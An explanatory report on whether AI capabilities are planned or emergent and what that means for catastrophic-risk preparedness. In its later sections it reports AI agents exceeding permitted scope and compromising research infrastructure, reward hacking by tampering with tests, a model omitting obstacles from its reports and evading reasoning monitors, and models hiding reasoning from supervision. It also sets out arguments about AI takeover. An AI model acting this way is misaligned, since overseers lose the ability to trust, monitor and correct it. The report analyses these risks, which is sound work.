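# Is AI progress planned or emergent, and what does the answer mean for catastrophic-risk preparedness?

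## What planned and emergent mean, and what preparation needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, software code and other output from patterns in very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. A small number of companies build the strongest models, and they decide in advance how much computing power to use, what data to use and which skills to reward. They then test each model to find out what it can do. The results often match the plan, but testers sometimes find a skill that nobody intended, or miss one that a user discovers months later.

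In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes both planned and emergent progress. He calls the company's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by putting more effort there, but has chosen other priorities. How much progress is planned and how much is emergent matters a great deal for preparedness, because preparing for a dangerous capability takes time, and there is little time to prepare if the capability is a surprise.

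### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These numbers start out random. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out in an explainer on emergence that nobody types in facts such as "apples grow on trees". Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the numbers, and any information about apples in the model comes from that procedure.

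In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts.

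Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For a single word, the loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one in two gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all the text. It falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, and researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the decline. But the text includes everything from recipes to legal judgments, so researchers cannot tell from a small drop in the average which tasks the model has just become able to do.

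After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to answer. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, describes the usual order. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of instructions and good responses. The next is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and a separate network (the reward model) learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on the size of the changes so that the model does not lose its command of language. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards results that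 can be checked automatically, such as a correct sum.

A developer's intentions show most plainly in post-training. In their survey, Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They also find that improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, though larger pretraining runs still help. After post-training, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a web browser or a memory, which can extend what it does without changing its parameters.

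A capability is a kind of task that a model can do when someone prompts it well and gives it the right tools, whether or not anyone has tested for it. For example, CSET notes that telling some models to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematics with no further training. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can show that a capability is present. It is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

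### Three questions that people run together

Whether an AI capability was planned or emergent is at least three questions. Did the developer aim at this capability and train for it? Could somebody have forecast it, at least roughly, before the model existed? And did it arrive gradually over successive models, or abruptly, with near-total failure in one model and success in the next? A planned skill is not necessarily foreseeable or gradual, as some invented cases show.

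Suppose a company wants a model that can draft valid patents in Finnish. It hires patent lawyers, builds a training set and tests every version. The first three versions pass 2, 3 and 2 per cent of the tests, and the fourth passes 70 per cent. The company planned for this ability from the start, but it still arrived abruptly, and nobody could have predicted when it would arrive from the first three scores.

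Now suppose a student tests five successive models on a skill the company has never thought about, identifying the region where the writer of an anonymous text grew up. The models score 20, 30, 41, 50 and 61 per cent. No one trained them for this, but the score rises by about ten points with each model, so the student can make a reasonable guess at the sixth model's score. The trend existed before she measured it, but nobody could use it as a warning until she did.

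Abruptness is also different from surprise. Suppose a company announces in March that its model will get a web browser and a payment card on 1 June. The model cannot book a train ticket on 31 May and can the next day, so the change is abrupt, but everyone has known the date since March. A gradual change can also be a surprise. For example, a chance discovery about training methods might start a slow improvement in a skill that every forecaster had expected to stay flat.

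In the philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) writes that people built neural networks deliberately, but that nobody can practically predict which abilities will appear as the networks grow. Both claims can be true because the first is about the system as a whole and the second is about its particular abilities. So "planned or emergent?" is best asked of one capability at a time.

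Even then, the line between planned and emergent is blurred. A developer that trains a model to write working code also gets a model that can help write malicious code. Whether the developer planned that ability depends on whether one counts it as part of programming or as a separate skill, and reasonable people will disagree.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "emergent", for which CSET separates two uses. The older one comes from the study of complex systems, where a system shows emergence if its overall behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, as with an ant colony or market prices. A car shows little emergence, because engineers can explain it part by part. By this standard, everything a neural network can do is emergent, or "discovered, not designed", in the phrase CSET quotes.

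That is a fair description of the technology, but it is too broad to answer this report's question. A skill that a company spent a year training for would count as emergent, as would one that nobody had imagined.

In the newer use, "emergent" describes abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly by researchers at Google, made this use popular. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. CSET observes that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims need both. A standard example is adding three-digit numbers, which models did poorly up to a certain size and then did well. Other researchers dispute whether such jumps are anything more than a product of how the tests are scored.

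In this report, "emergent" alone means unplanned: nobody specifically trained for the capability, and somebody found it afterwards. This is narrower than the complex-systems sense and makes no claim about speed. Sudden emergence is always labelled "emergent (abrupt)". Official documents do not follow this convention. Bengio and colleagues' glossary, for instance, reserves the term for capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. That definition is mostly about forecasting. Readers of policy papers therefore have to check which meaning the writer intends.

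### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Three examples cover most of what governments and AI companies mean by the term. One is using AI to help make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would still hold novices back.

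Another is large cyberattacks, for example on power or hospital systems. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, according to the same survey. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts on its own with software tools) found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The last is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The evidence here is thinner. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds that current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties but that stronger evidence is needed.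 The review rates the plausibility as weak, but it attributes this rating to immature tests and states that it is not a finding of low risk. Pachocki offers a smaller incident as a caution. It involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their permitted scope.

### Lead time and response time

Preparedness can mean many things, from vaccine stocks to software patches. Underneath all of them lies one condition. Lead time is the time between a usable warning of a dangerous capability and the arrival of that capability. Response time is the time needed to put adequate protection in place after the warning. Preparation succeeds only if

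lead time ≥ response time.

If the warning comes in January and the capability in September, the lead time is eight months. If protection takes fourteen months to put in place, that leaves a six-month gap. An earlier warning, a later arrival or a faster response would narrow it.

A warning is "usable" in that definition only if it is specific enough to act on. A health ministry can act on a test result that shows a model completing most of the steps of a specific attack, but not on a general remark that AI may one day be dangerous. Governments can also have much less lead time than developers, because AI companies run internal systems that are more capable than the public ones and keep many of their test results to themselves.

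Response times vary even more. A company can add a filter to its own product without asking anybody. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Even describing the situation can take too long. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer by the team that produced the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, explains that the field moves too fast for one report a year and that the team would publish updates in between. This is minor evidence, but writing a report is among the easier responses to a new risk.

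Warning can start earlier when a developer aimed at the capability. A plan exists before training begins and gives those who know of it a warning, though it does not settle when the developer will succeed, as the Finnish patents show. The first warning of an unplanned capability may be a test on a finished model that already has it. CSET describes an experiment by RAND, an American research institute, in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. But designing and carrying out such trials took almost a year after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so if the model had helped, the warning would have come about a year after the capability.

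Forecasting affects lead time most directly, because a good forecast gives warning. Its margin of error matters as much as its central estimate. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability in 24 months, with anything from 10 to 40 plausible, and protection takes 18 months to put in place. If the capability arrives in 24 months, protection will be ready six months early, but if it arrives in 10, protection will be eight months late. A forecast can also be accurate about benchmark scores without predicting their consequences outside the laboratory, which may be harder to predict and are what a ministry has to prepare for.

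When a capability arrives gradually, defenders can study weaker versions of it first. This helps only if someone is measuring the capability and it grows slowly enough for defenders to respond. If it rises smoothly from harmless to dangerous in five months, a response that takes a year will come too late. Testing may also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. A capability that had grown steadily would then seem sudden to the people watching for it.

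Developers have tried to turn this into procedure by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. The companies that added extra safeguards in 2025 went further by acting when they could not rule out the danger, without waiting to confirm it. This gives earlier warning but causes some false alarms, and it still depends on testing for the right capability. If nobody aimed at a capability, forecast it or watched it grow, the lead time is zero or less, and only protection already in place can meet the condition.

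## The view that progress is planned

People who think AI progress is mostly planned point out that developers choose the data, computing power, rewards and training objective, and decide when to stop training and whether to release the model. On this view, the large gains of recent years came where companies had directed their effort, and skills that nobody aimed for are the exception.

People who hold the planned view think that whoever controls the inputs to training largely controls which skills a model learns, even if no one understands what goes on inside it. Similarly, a brewer can make the same beer every year without knowing the biochemistry of yeast, because the ingredients and the temperature reliably determine the result.

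### How a developer trains one chosen skill

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fits this view best, because a developer can use it to train a model on a single kind of task. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty software. Its engineers first build a task environment, a sealed-off computer containing a faulty program, tools for editing it and an instruction to fix it. They add a checker, here a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The company needs thousands of these environments, with different programs and faults.

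The model then attempts the same repair several times. It picks its words partly at random, so one attempt finds the faulty line and another rewrites the wrong file. After each attempt, the checker runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.

Next, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable. A common way to do this is to compare each reward with the average reward for that task:

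change in parameters ∝ Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) × ∇ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *R̄* is the average reward over all attempts, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to that whole attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, so the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new tasks.

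The formula also shows why the method can improve a weak skill but does little to create a new one. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 2 per cent chance of any success in 16 attempts, compared with about 81 per cent for a model that succeeds once in ten. Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, until the model succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

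Once the environments exist, training needs few people. A computer can check a repair in seconds or minutes, and developers can reuse the same environments for the next model. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who trains models, reported in an April 2026 blog post that even small models fairly easily reached skill levels that had previously required the best models, with more than a trillion parameters. He wrote that the main bottleneck was setting up the environments and collecting enough worked examples, and that model size and computing power mattered less. He gave no figures, so this is one practitioner's experience, but it explains how a chosen skill could improve a great deal in a few months.

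The method favours skills that are easy to check. A program can test whether code runs, a sum is right or a formal proof is valid. It cannot readily judge whether a research question was worth asking, and people who could might need years. A developer can use people or another model as graders, but people are slow and a model can be wrong. In his essay, Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to quantify. If the planned view is right, fast gains should appear first in work where success can be tested easily and reliably.

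### Millidge's argument about sudden gains in one skill

Millidge's post was about the skill of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. He argued more generally that when a model improves hugely at one skill and modestly at everything else, the cause is usually targeted data and environments. In his view, extra pretraining gives broad and fairly modest gains at exponentially rising cost, and new network designs and better training procedures seldom cause such a jump. His examples are mathematics olympiads, programming olympiads and software engineering by AI agents, where models improved sharply once developers worked on those skills. He thinks that models have a lot of unused capacity that focused training brings out.

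If Millidge is right, an outsider can learn something about how a company trained a model from the model's test scores. An even rise across all tests suggests a larger pretraining run, while a jump in one field suggests that somebody built training environments for that field. But companies rarely publish lists of their training environments, so outsiders can seldom check the inference. Millidge called the post highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

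Beren Millidge had made a fuller case the year before, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He objected to dividing AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", where the second term covers everything the first does not explain, and argued that much of that remainder is better data. He compared Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with Qwen3, a newer one from the Chinese company Alibaba. By his account, the two have practically identical designs and training setups, yet Qwen3 is far better, almost entirely because its data is larger in volume and much closer to the skills that people test. He added that Llama 2 is probably still better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures.

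Developers' spending also supports this view. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Some of that money pays doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and model answers for the skills a developer wants. Developers also commission pixel-accurate replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for agents to practise in.

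Millidge proposed holding computing power fixed and training old and new model designs on old and new data, to see whether the change in design or the change in data matters more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. The models ranged from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the recent OLMo-2, and the data ranged from a small 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and better-filtered one from 2025. The article warns against the simplest reading of the result, which is that data engineering accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

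Other evidence suggests that progress depends on computing power. Developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Most of the innovations that the group tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale, and together these accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement. The apparent progress from new ideas may therefore be largely an effect of bigger computers.

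Both studies concern pretraining, so neither directly tests Millidge's claim about reinforcement learning. People choose both the data and the computing power, so the planned view holds in some form whichever accounts for most of the improvement. It is stronger if targeted data does, because a developer then chooses which skills improve. If computing power does, the developer mainly chooses how much a model improves and has much less choice over which skills improve.

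Millidge also thought that the need for so much hand-made training material put human-level AI somewhat further away, since covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive. Many holders of the planned view would not expect this conclusion. AI agents could remove that limit by building the environments themselves, but they were not good at it in 2026. OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29 per cent of attempts, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

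### OpenAI's planning record

If progress is planned, companies should be able to say what they will build and then build it. Pachocki's account of OpenAI is a partial record of one such plan. He writes that around 2017, several of the company's projects kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned for and focused its research on a few directions that could scale with it. He wrote this nine years later, after the strategy had succeeded. The early projects included programs that learned by playing against themselves, robotics and a language network that led to the GPT models, and he calls the language network the most notable "in retrospect". OpenAI planned to scale up, but it does not seem to have known at the time which of its projects would matter most.

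OpenAI set dates for its later goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025, when it announced that it wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, highlighted Pachocki's unusually specific statement of both dates. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported them alongside the company's plans for computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more cautious about the first date and called it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he answered with the 2028 goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes him as preferring to define an automated researcher rather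 than look for a definition of general intelligence that would satisfy everyone.

A definition of the intern was public well before the deadline. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an autonomous system for tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) still includes some tasks that take a few days, but it describes the tasks as "well-defined" and the system as working under human direction. That sounds weaker than "autonomous", although supervision is normal for an intern.

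Gear Live (2026), a technology site, observed that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. Much of the evidence also concerned how much researchers used the system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that this is not the same as tripling the research. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown over the same period. The success rates are more informative, because they show that over the preceding six months a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

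The November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives newer figures. In October, agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. A month after OpenAI had declared the goal met, its agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of the longer tasks without help. Part of the improvement may also be a selection effect, because researchers could have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

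The breakdown by type of work fits poorly with the prediction that easily checked skills improve first. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding in 79 per cent of tasks, but succeeded in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded in 69 per cent of communication tasks and 43 per cent of tasks in building research infrastructure. Code is easier to test than prose, so the prediction implies that agents should have done better at the coding tasks. The tasks may have differed greatly in difficulty, so the figures do not refute the prediction, but ease of checking is clearly not the only factor.

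OpenAI named a capability eleven months ahead and roughly achieved it on time, by a fairly generous definition. This supports the planned view, but it is a single case, and the 2028 goal is not yet due. A company can also drop an internal goal without telling anyone, so outsiders hear more about the plans that worked than about those that failed.

In one public case, a company's plan broke down because of how the systems it was training behaved. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

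### The argument about responsibility

Part of the case for the planned view is moral. It appears in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", 2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay. The news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reposted it from a WeChat account in September 2026, with a note that the views were the writer's own.

The writer objects to Pachocki's phrase that AI is "grown more than designed", arguing that it casts engineers as gardeners, who have only limited responsibility for a plant because nature supplies the seed and the weather. In AI, people write the loss function, filter the data, choose the method for adjusting the network, approve the computing budget, stop the training and release the model. The adjustment method follows rules that people have defined at every step, but they do not understand the patterns that form inside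 the network. The writer considers this a gap in empirical knowledge that more research can close.

The writer's main conclusion is that people may be able to control something even if they cannot explain it. Nobody can predict the full chain of causes in a financial crisis, but people don't conclude from this that the market economy is no longer under human control and that stock exchanges must close.

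This argument is persuasive about responsibility. A company that chose the inputs and pressed the switches cannot blame nature for the result, and people commonly hold manufacturers responsible for harm they did not foresee but could have tested for. The argument is less persuasive about control. Financial crises do great damage even though people wrote all the rules of the market, and regulators sometimes suspend trading because they cannot tell what will happen next. Being able to switch off a model limits the damage only if somebody notices the danger in time. For preparedness, the gap in understanding that the writer concedes matters more than who is to blame.

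### What holders infer for preparedness

If developers choose which skills improve, their preparations leave evidence of a dangerous skill before it exists, because somebody has to commission the environments, hire the experts and write the checker. Suppose a company needs five months to build environments for a dangerous skill and two months to train on them. An inspector who sees the first order has seven months of warning that they would not have if they saw only the finished model.

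OpenAI's research goal is a real example of such a warning. The company's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for several dangers, including AI that improves AI. In its November 2026 safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement. Anyone who had watched the October 2025 livestream knew more than a year earlier that OpenAI was working toward this capability. They did not know when a model would cross the threshold or what safeguards it would need, so the warning was early but not very specific.

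A company that chooses its targets can also refuse some, as OpenAI did when it gave mathematics research a lower priority. Refusal does not necessarily slow a company down, though. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with its Astra models. OpenAI reported that computing power for the affected kind of training on Astra fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while the amount for other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The company concluded that debates about the pace of AI should cover where computing power goes after its use is restricted.

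The same reasoning supports disclosure. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. It adds that publishing such figures does not mean it intends to pursue that process fully. A regulator could go further and ask companies to report what they reward in training. If Millidge is right that environments are the scarce ingredient, rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would miss part of the danger, because a smaller laboratory could build similar environments and train a smaller model on them. One company's refusal would also cause only a limited delay.

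Other people who stress human control support different policies. The Huxiu commentary calls for thorough safety work but rejects coordinated slowdowns, mandatory standards and outside audits because they would preserve the lead of the companies and countries already ahead. It favors open models that anyone can inspect.

### Did anyone foresee the side effects?

The main objection to the planned view is that hitting a target does not show that anyone foresaw what else would come with it. When a model's attempt passes an automated check, training strengthens everything the model did in that attempt. If the task is to repair a program until it passes its tests, training reinforces tampering with the tests just as strongly as repairing the program, as long as the tests pass. The developer chose the reward but may never have considered the way the model found to earn it.

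OpenAI's recent models show side effects of this general kind, although the company has not traced each one to a cause. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and that monitoring is one of the company's main safety tools. It is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI planned either change.

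Supporters of the planned view reply that once developers know about a side effect, they can measure it and train against it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the public product's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did so, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Supporters can add that developers can often foresee the broad type of side effect, even when they cannot foresee the details. A company that rewards agents for persistence on hard computer tasks should expect some of them to persist when they ought to stop.

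The reply works for faults that show up early and do limited harm. OpenAI wrote its test after an incident had revealed what to test for, so it had no lead time for that first incident. The result also comes from the company's own test, which covers one kind of overreach. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so good results in such tests are weaker evidence.

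## The view that capabilities emerge

On the emergent view, training normally produces side effects of this kind. A developer chooses a score and a procedure for raising it, and the procedure produces whatever internal methods raise the score. Nobody specifies those methods, and a method that helps with one task may also work on many others. Developers therefore learn what a model can do by testing it, and they find skills beyond the ones they aimed for.

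Older software was easier to understand. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could have explained every number in it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would have left out any part whose purpose they did not know. Engineers can read every number in a language model too, but they usually cannot say what a given number is for. As Havlík explains, an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole, so there is no single part to inspect.

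### A skill that nobody asked for

Suppose the training text includes the records of a fruit warehouse. One line gives an opening stock of 412 crates, sales of 137 and a closing stock of 275. In pretraining, the model has to predict the number that follows the words "closing stock". (For simplicity, treat the number as a single word.)

Early on, the model may have learned only that a three-digit number comes next. There are 900 of those, so spreading probability evenly gives the right one a probability of 1/900 and a loss of about 6.8. Once the model has learned that closing stock rarely exceeds opening stock, only the 313 numbers from 100 to 412 remain, and the loss falls to about 5.7. A rough estimate, accurate to within 20 crates, leaves 41 numbers and a loss of 3.7. If the model learns a working method of subtraction and gives 275 a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

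At each step, training strengthens whatever produced the better prediction. Memorising answers helps a little, but there are about 400,000 ways to subtract one three-digit number from a larger one, and storing them all would take up much more of the network than a general method. The general method also works for bank balances and ages at death. The network therefore learns to subtract, although the developer trained it only to predict text.

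Nobody would notice when the model learned to subtract unless they gave it a subtraction problem. Suppose one word in a million depends on a subtraction like this. Learning to subtract would lower the loss on that word by 6.7, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0000067, which is far too little to see on a training curve.

GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, is a real case much like this. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right after seeing some solved examples. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling a memorised table. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the broader claim that predicting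 text requires understanding the world. The arithmetic results support the more modest claim that training a model to predict text favours some general methods that nobody programmed into it.

### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* is the most prominent recent statement of this view. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" because it comes mainly from repeating one simple optimisation step many times with enormous computing power. The resulting system works through abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole system acts. Pachocki regards even new training algorithms as largely discoveries people made while working towards bigger computers.

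Others in the field use the same comparison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that these systems are grown more than built. Amodei likens the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, points out that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

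But the emergent view depends on not knowing what a system will do, which is different from not knowing how it works. A gardener who plants a tomato seed may not know how the seed grows, but she knows months ahead that she will get tomatoes. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott also cautions that any metaphor has weaknesses and that researchers do know some things about how language models work.

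Pachocki's argument for the second kind of ignorance concerns generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of it and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, a developer cannot work out from a list of training tasks what else the model will be able to do. It has to train the model and test it, which is why he calls large training runs experiments. He adds that a model can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, and that the more human skills it surpasses, the harder it is to tell exactly how capable it is.

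Much of the essay applies this problem to a model's values. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the result depends on whether training covered situations like the ones the model later encounters. They can also try to bring out good behaviour the model picked up in pretraining, but enough further training on very hard goals can teach it to bend well-meaning reasoning to serve those goals. Pachocki concludes that checking how a model has turned out is arguably even more important at present than the methods for aligning it.

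OpenAI checks mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and supervision can teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any reasoning down. If he is right, developers are losing one of their best tools for discovering unplanned behaviour while the models become more capable of it.

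As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki is in a good position to know how often training results surprise people, but he does not say which ones did. The one breakthrough he describes in any detail came from RLSlow, a project on training models to reason, which convinced him in mid-2023 that OpenAI could scale up that training.

His remarks on priorities support the planned view. He explains that OpenAI gave mathematics research lower priority because he considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the essay, reads this as confirmation that companies can steer capabilities to some extent, and he regrets that OpenAI is steering towards self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's companion post also stresses that people still set its research priorities. This is compatible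 with emergence, because a company can know how to improve a skill without knowing what else will improve along with it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger conclusion

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present an argument that starts from the same premise and ends with human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the steps. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Humans later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. Training likewise selects a model for behaviour that looks helpful, but may give it an inner drive that produces helpful behaviour only under training conditions. With more power over its surroundings, the model might satisfy that drive in a way nobody wanted,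 for example by drugging people to make them express happiness.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the drives an AI could have would be compatible with human flourishing in all circumstances, and that training is therefore very unlikely to produce one of them. They expect a superhuman AI to pursue its own aims persistently and to win any conflict with humanity, and they want collective action to stop anyone from building one.

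One example used to support this view involves OpenAI's model o1, which was asked to break into computer systems and retrieve files. The programmers had failed to start one of the servers. The model found an open port and started the server itself, although nobody had trained it or asked it to do that. This is good evidence that models find unplanned routes to a goal. It is weaker evidence about inner drives, because o1 was still working on the task its testers had set.

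The argument also moves from not knowing what training will produce to near-certainty that the product will be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this step by comparing AI to Stockfish, a chess program that will predictably beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. But that prediction rests on a long record of games, and superhuman AI has no such record. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes a different step, the claim that a superhuman AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares badly underestimate how easily people will keep control. A reader can reject their conclusion for either reason and still accept that capabilities emerge.

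### Three abilities that researchers found

Learning from examples in the prompt is the best-known ability that a language model gained without training aimed at it. A user shows the model a few solved cases and then a new one, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. This ability appeared in GPT-2, which Radford, Wu, Child and colleagues (2019) describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave the model pairs of matching English and French sentences, followed by a sentence to translate. The translations were poor, but the researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English web pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

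The ability was no longer a surprise in GPT-3, a year later. Brown and colleagues expected it to improve with size and tested this by building a model more than a hundred times larger, still trained only to predict text. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64 per cent with no examples in the prompt and 71 per cent with many. In October 2021, seventeen months after the GPT-3 paper, Min, Lewis, Zettlemoyer and Hajishirzi published *MetaICL*, in which they trained models specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, using 142 sets of language tasks.

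Researchers had trained some models to write out their reasoning before anyone found that large models could do it without such training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model would solve harder problems if the examples in its prompt included the intermediate steps. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with ordinary examples and 57 per cent with eight examples that showed the reasoning. The gain appeared only in very large models, which made this a standard case of an emergent (abrupt) ability.

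This capability became a training target almost immediately. In March 2022, two months after the first version of that paper, Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman described in *STaR* training a model on its own written-out solutions when they ended in correct answers. OpenAI's RLSlow results came about a year later.

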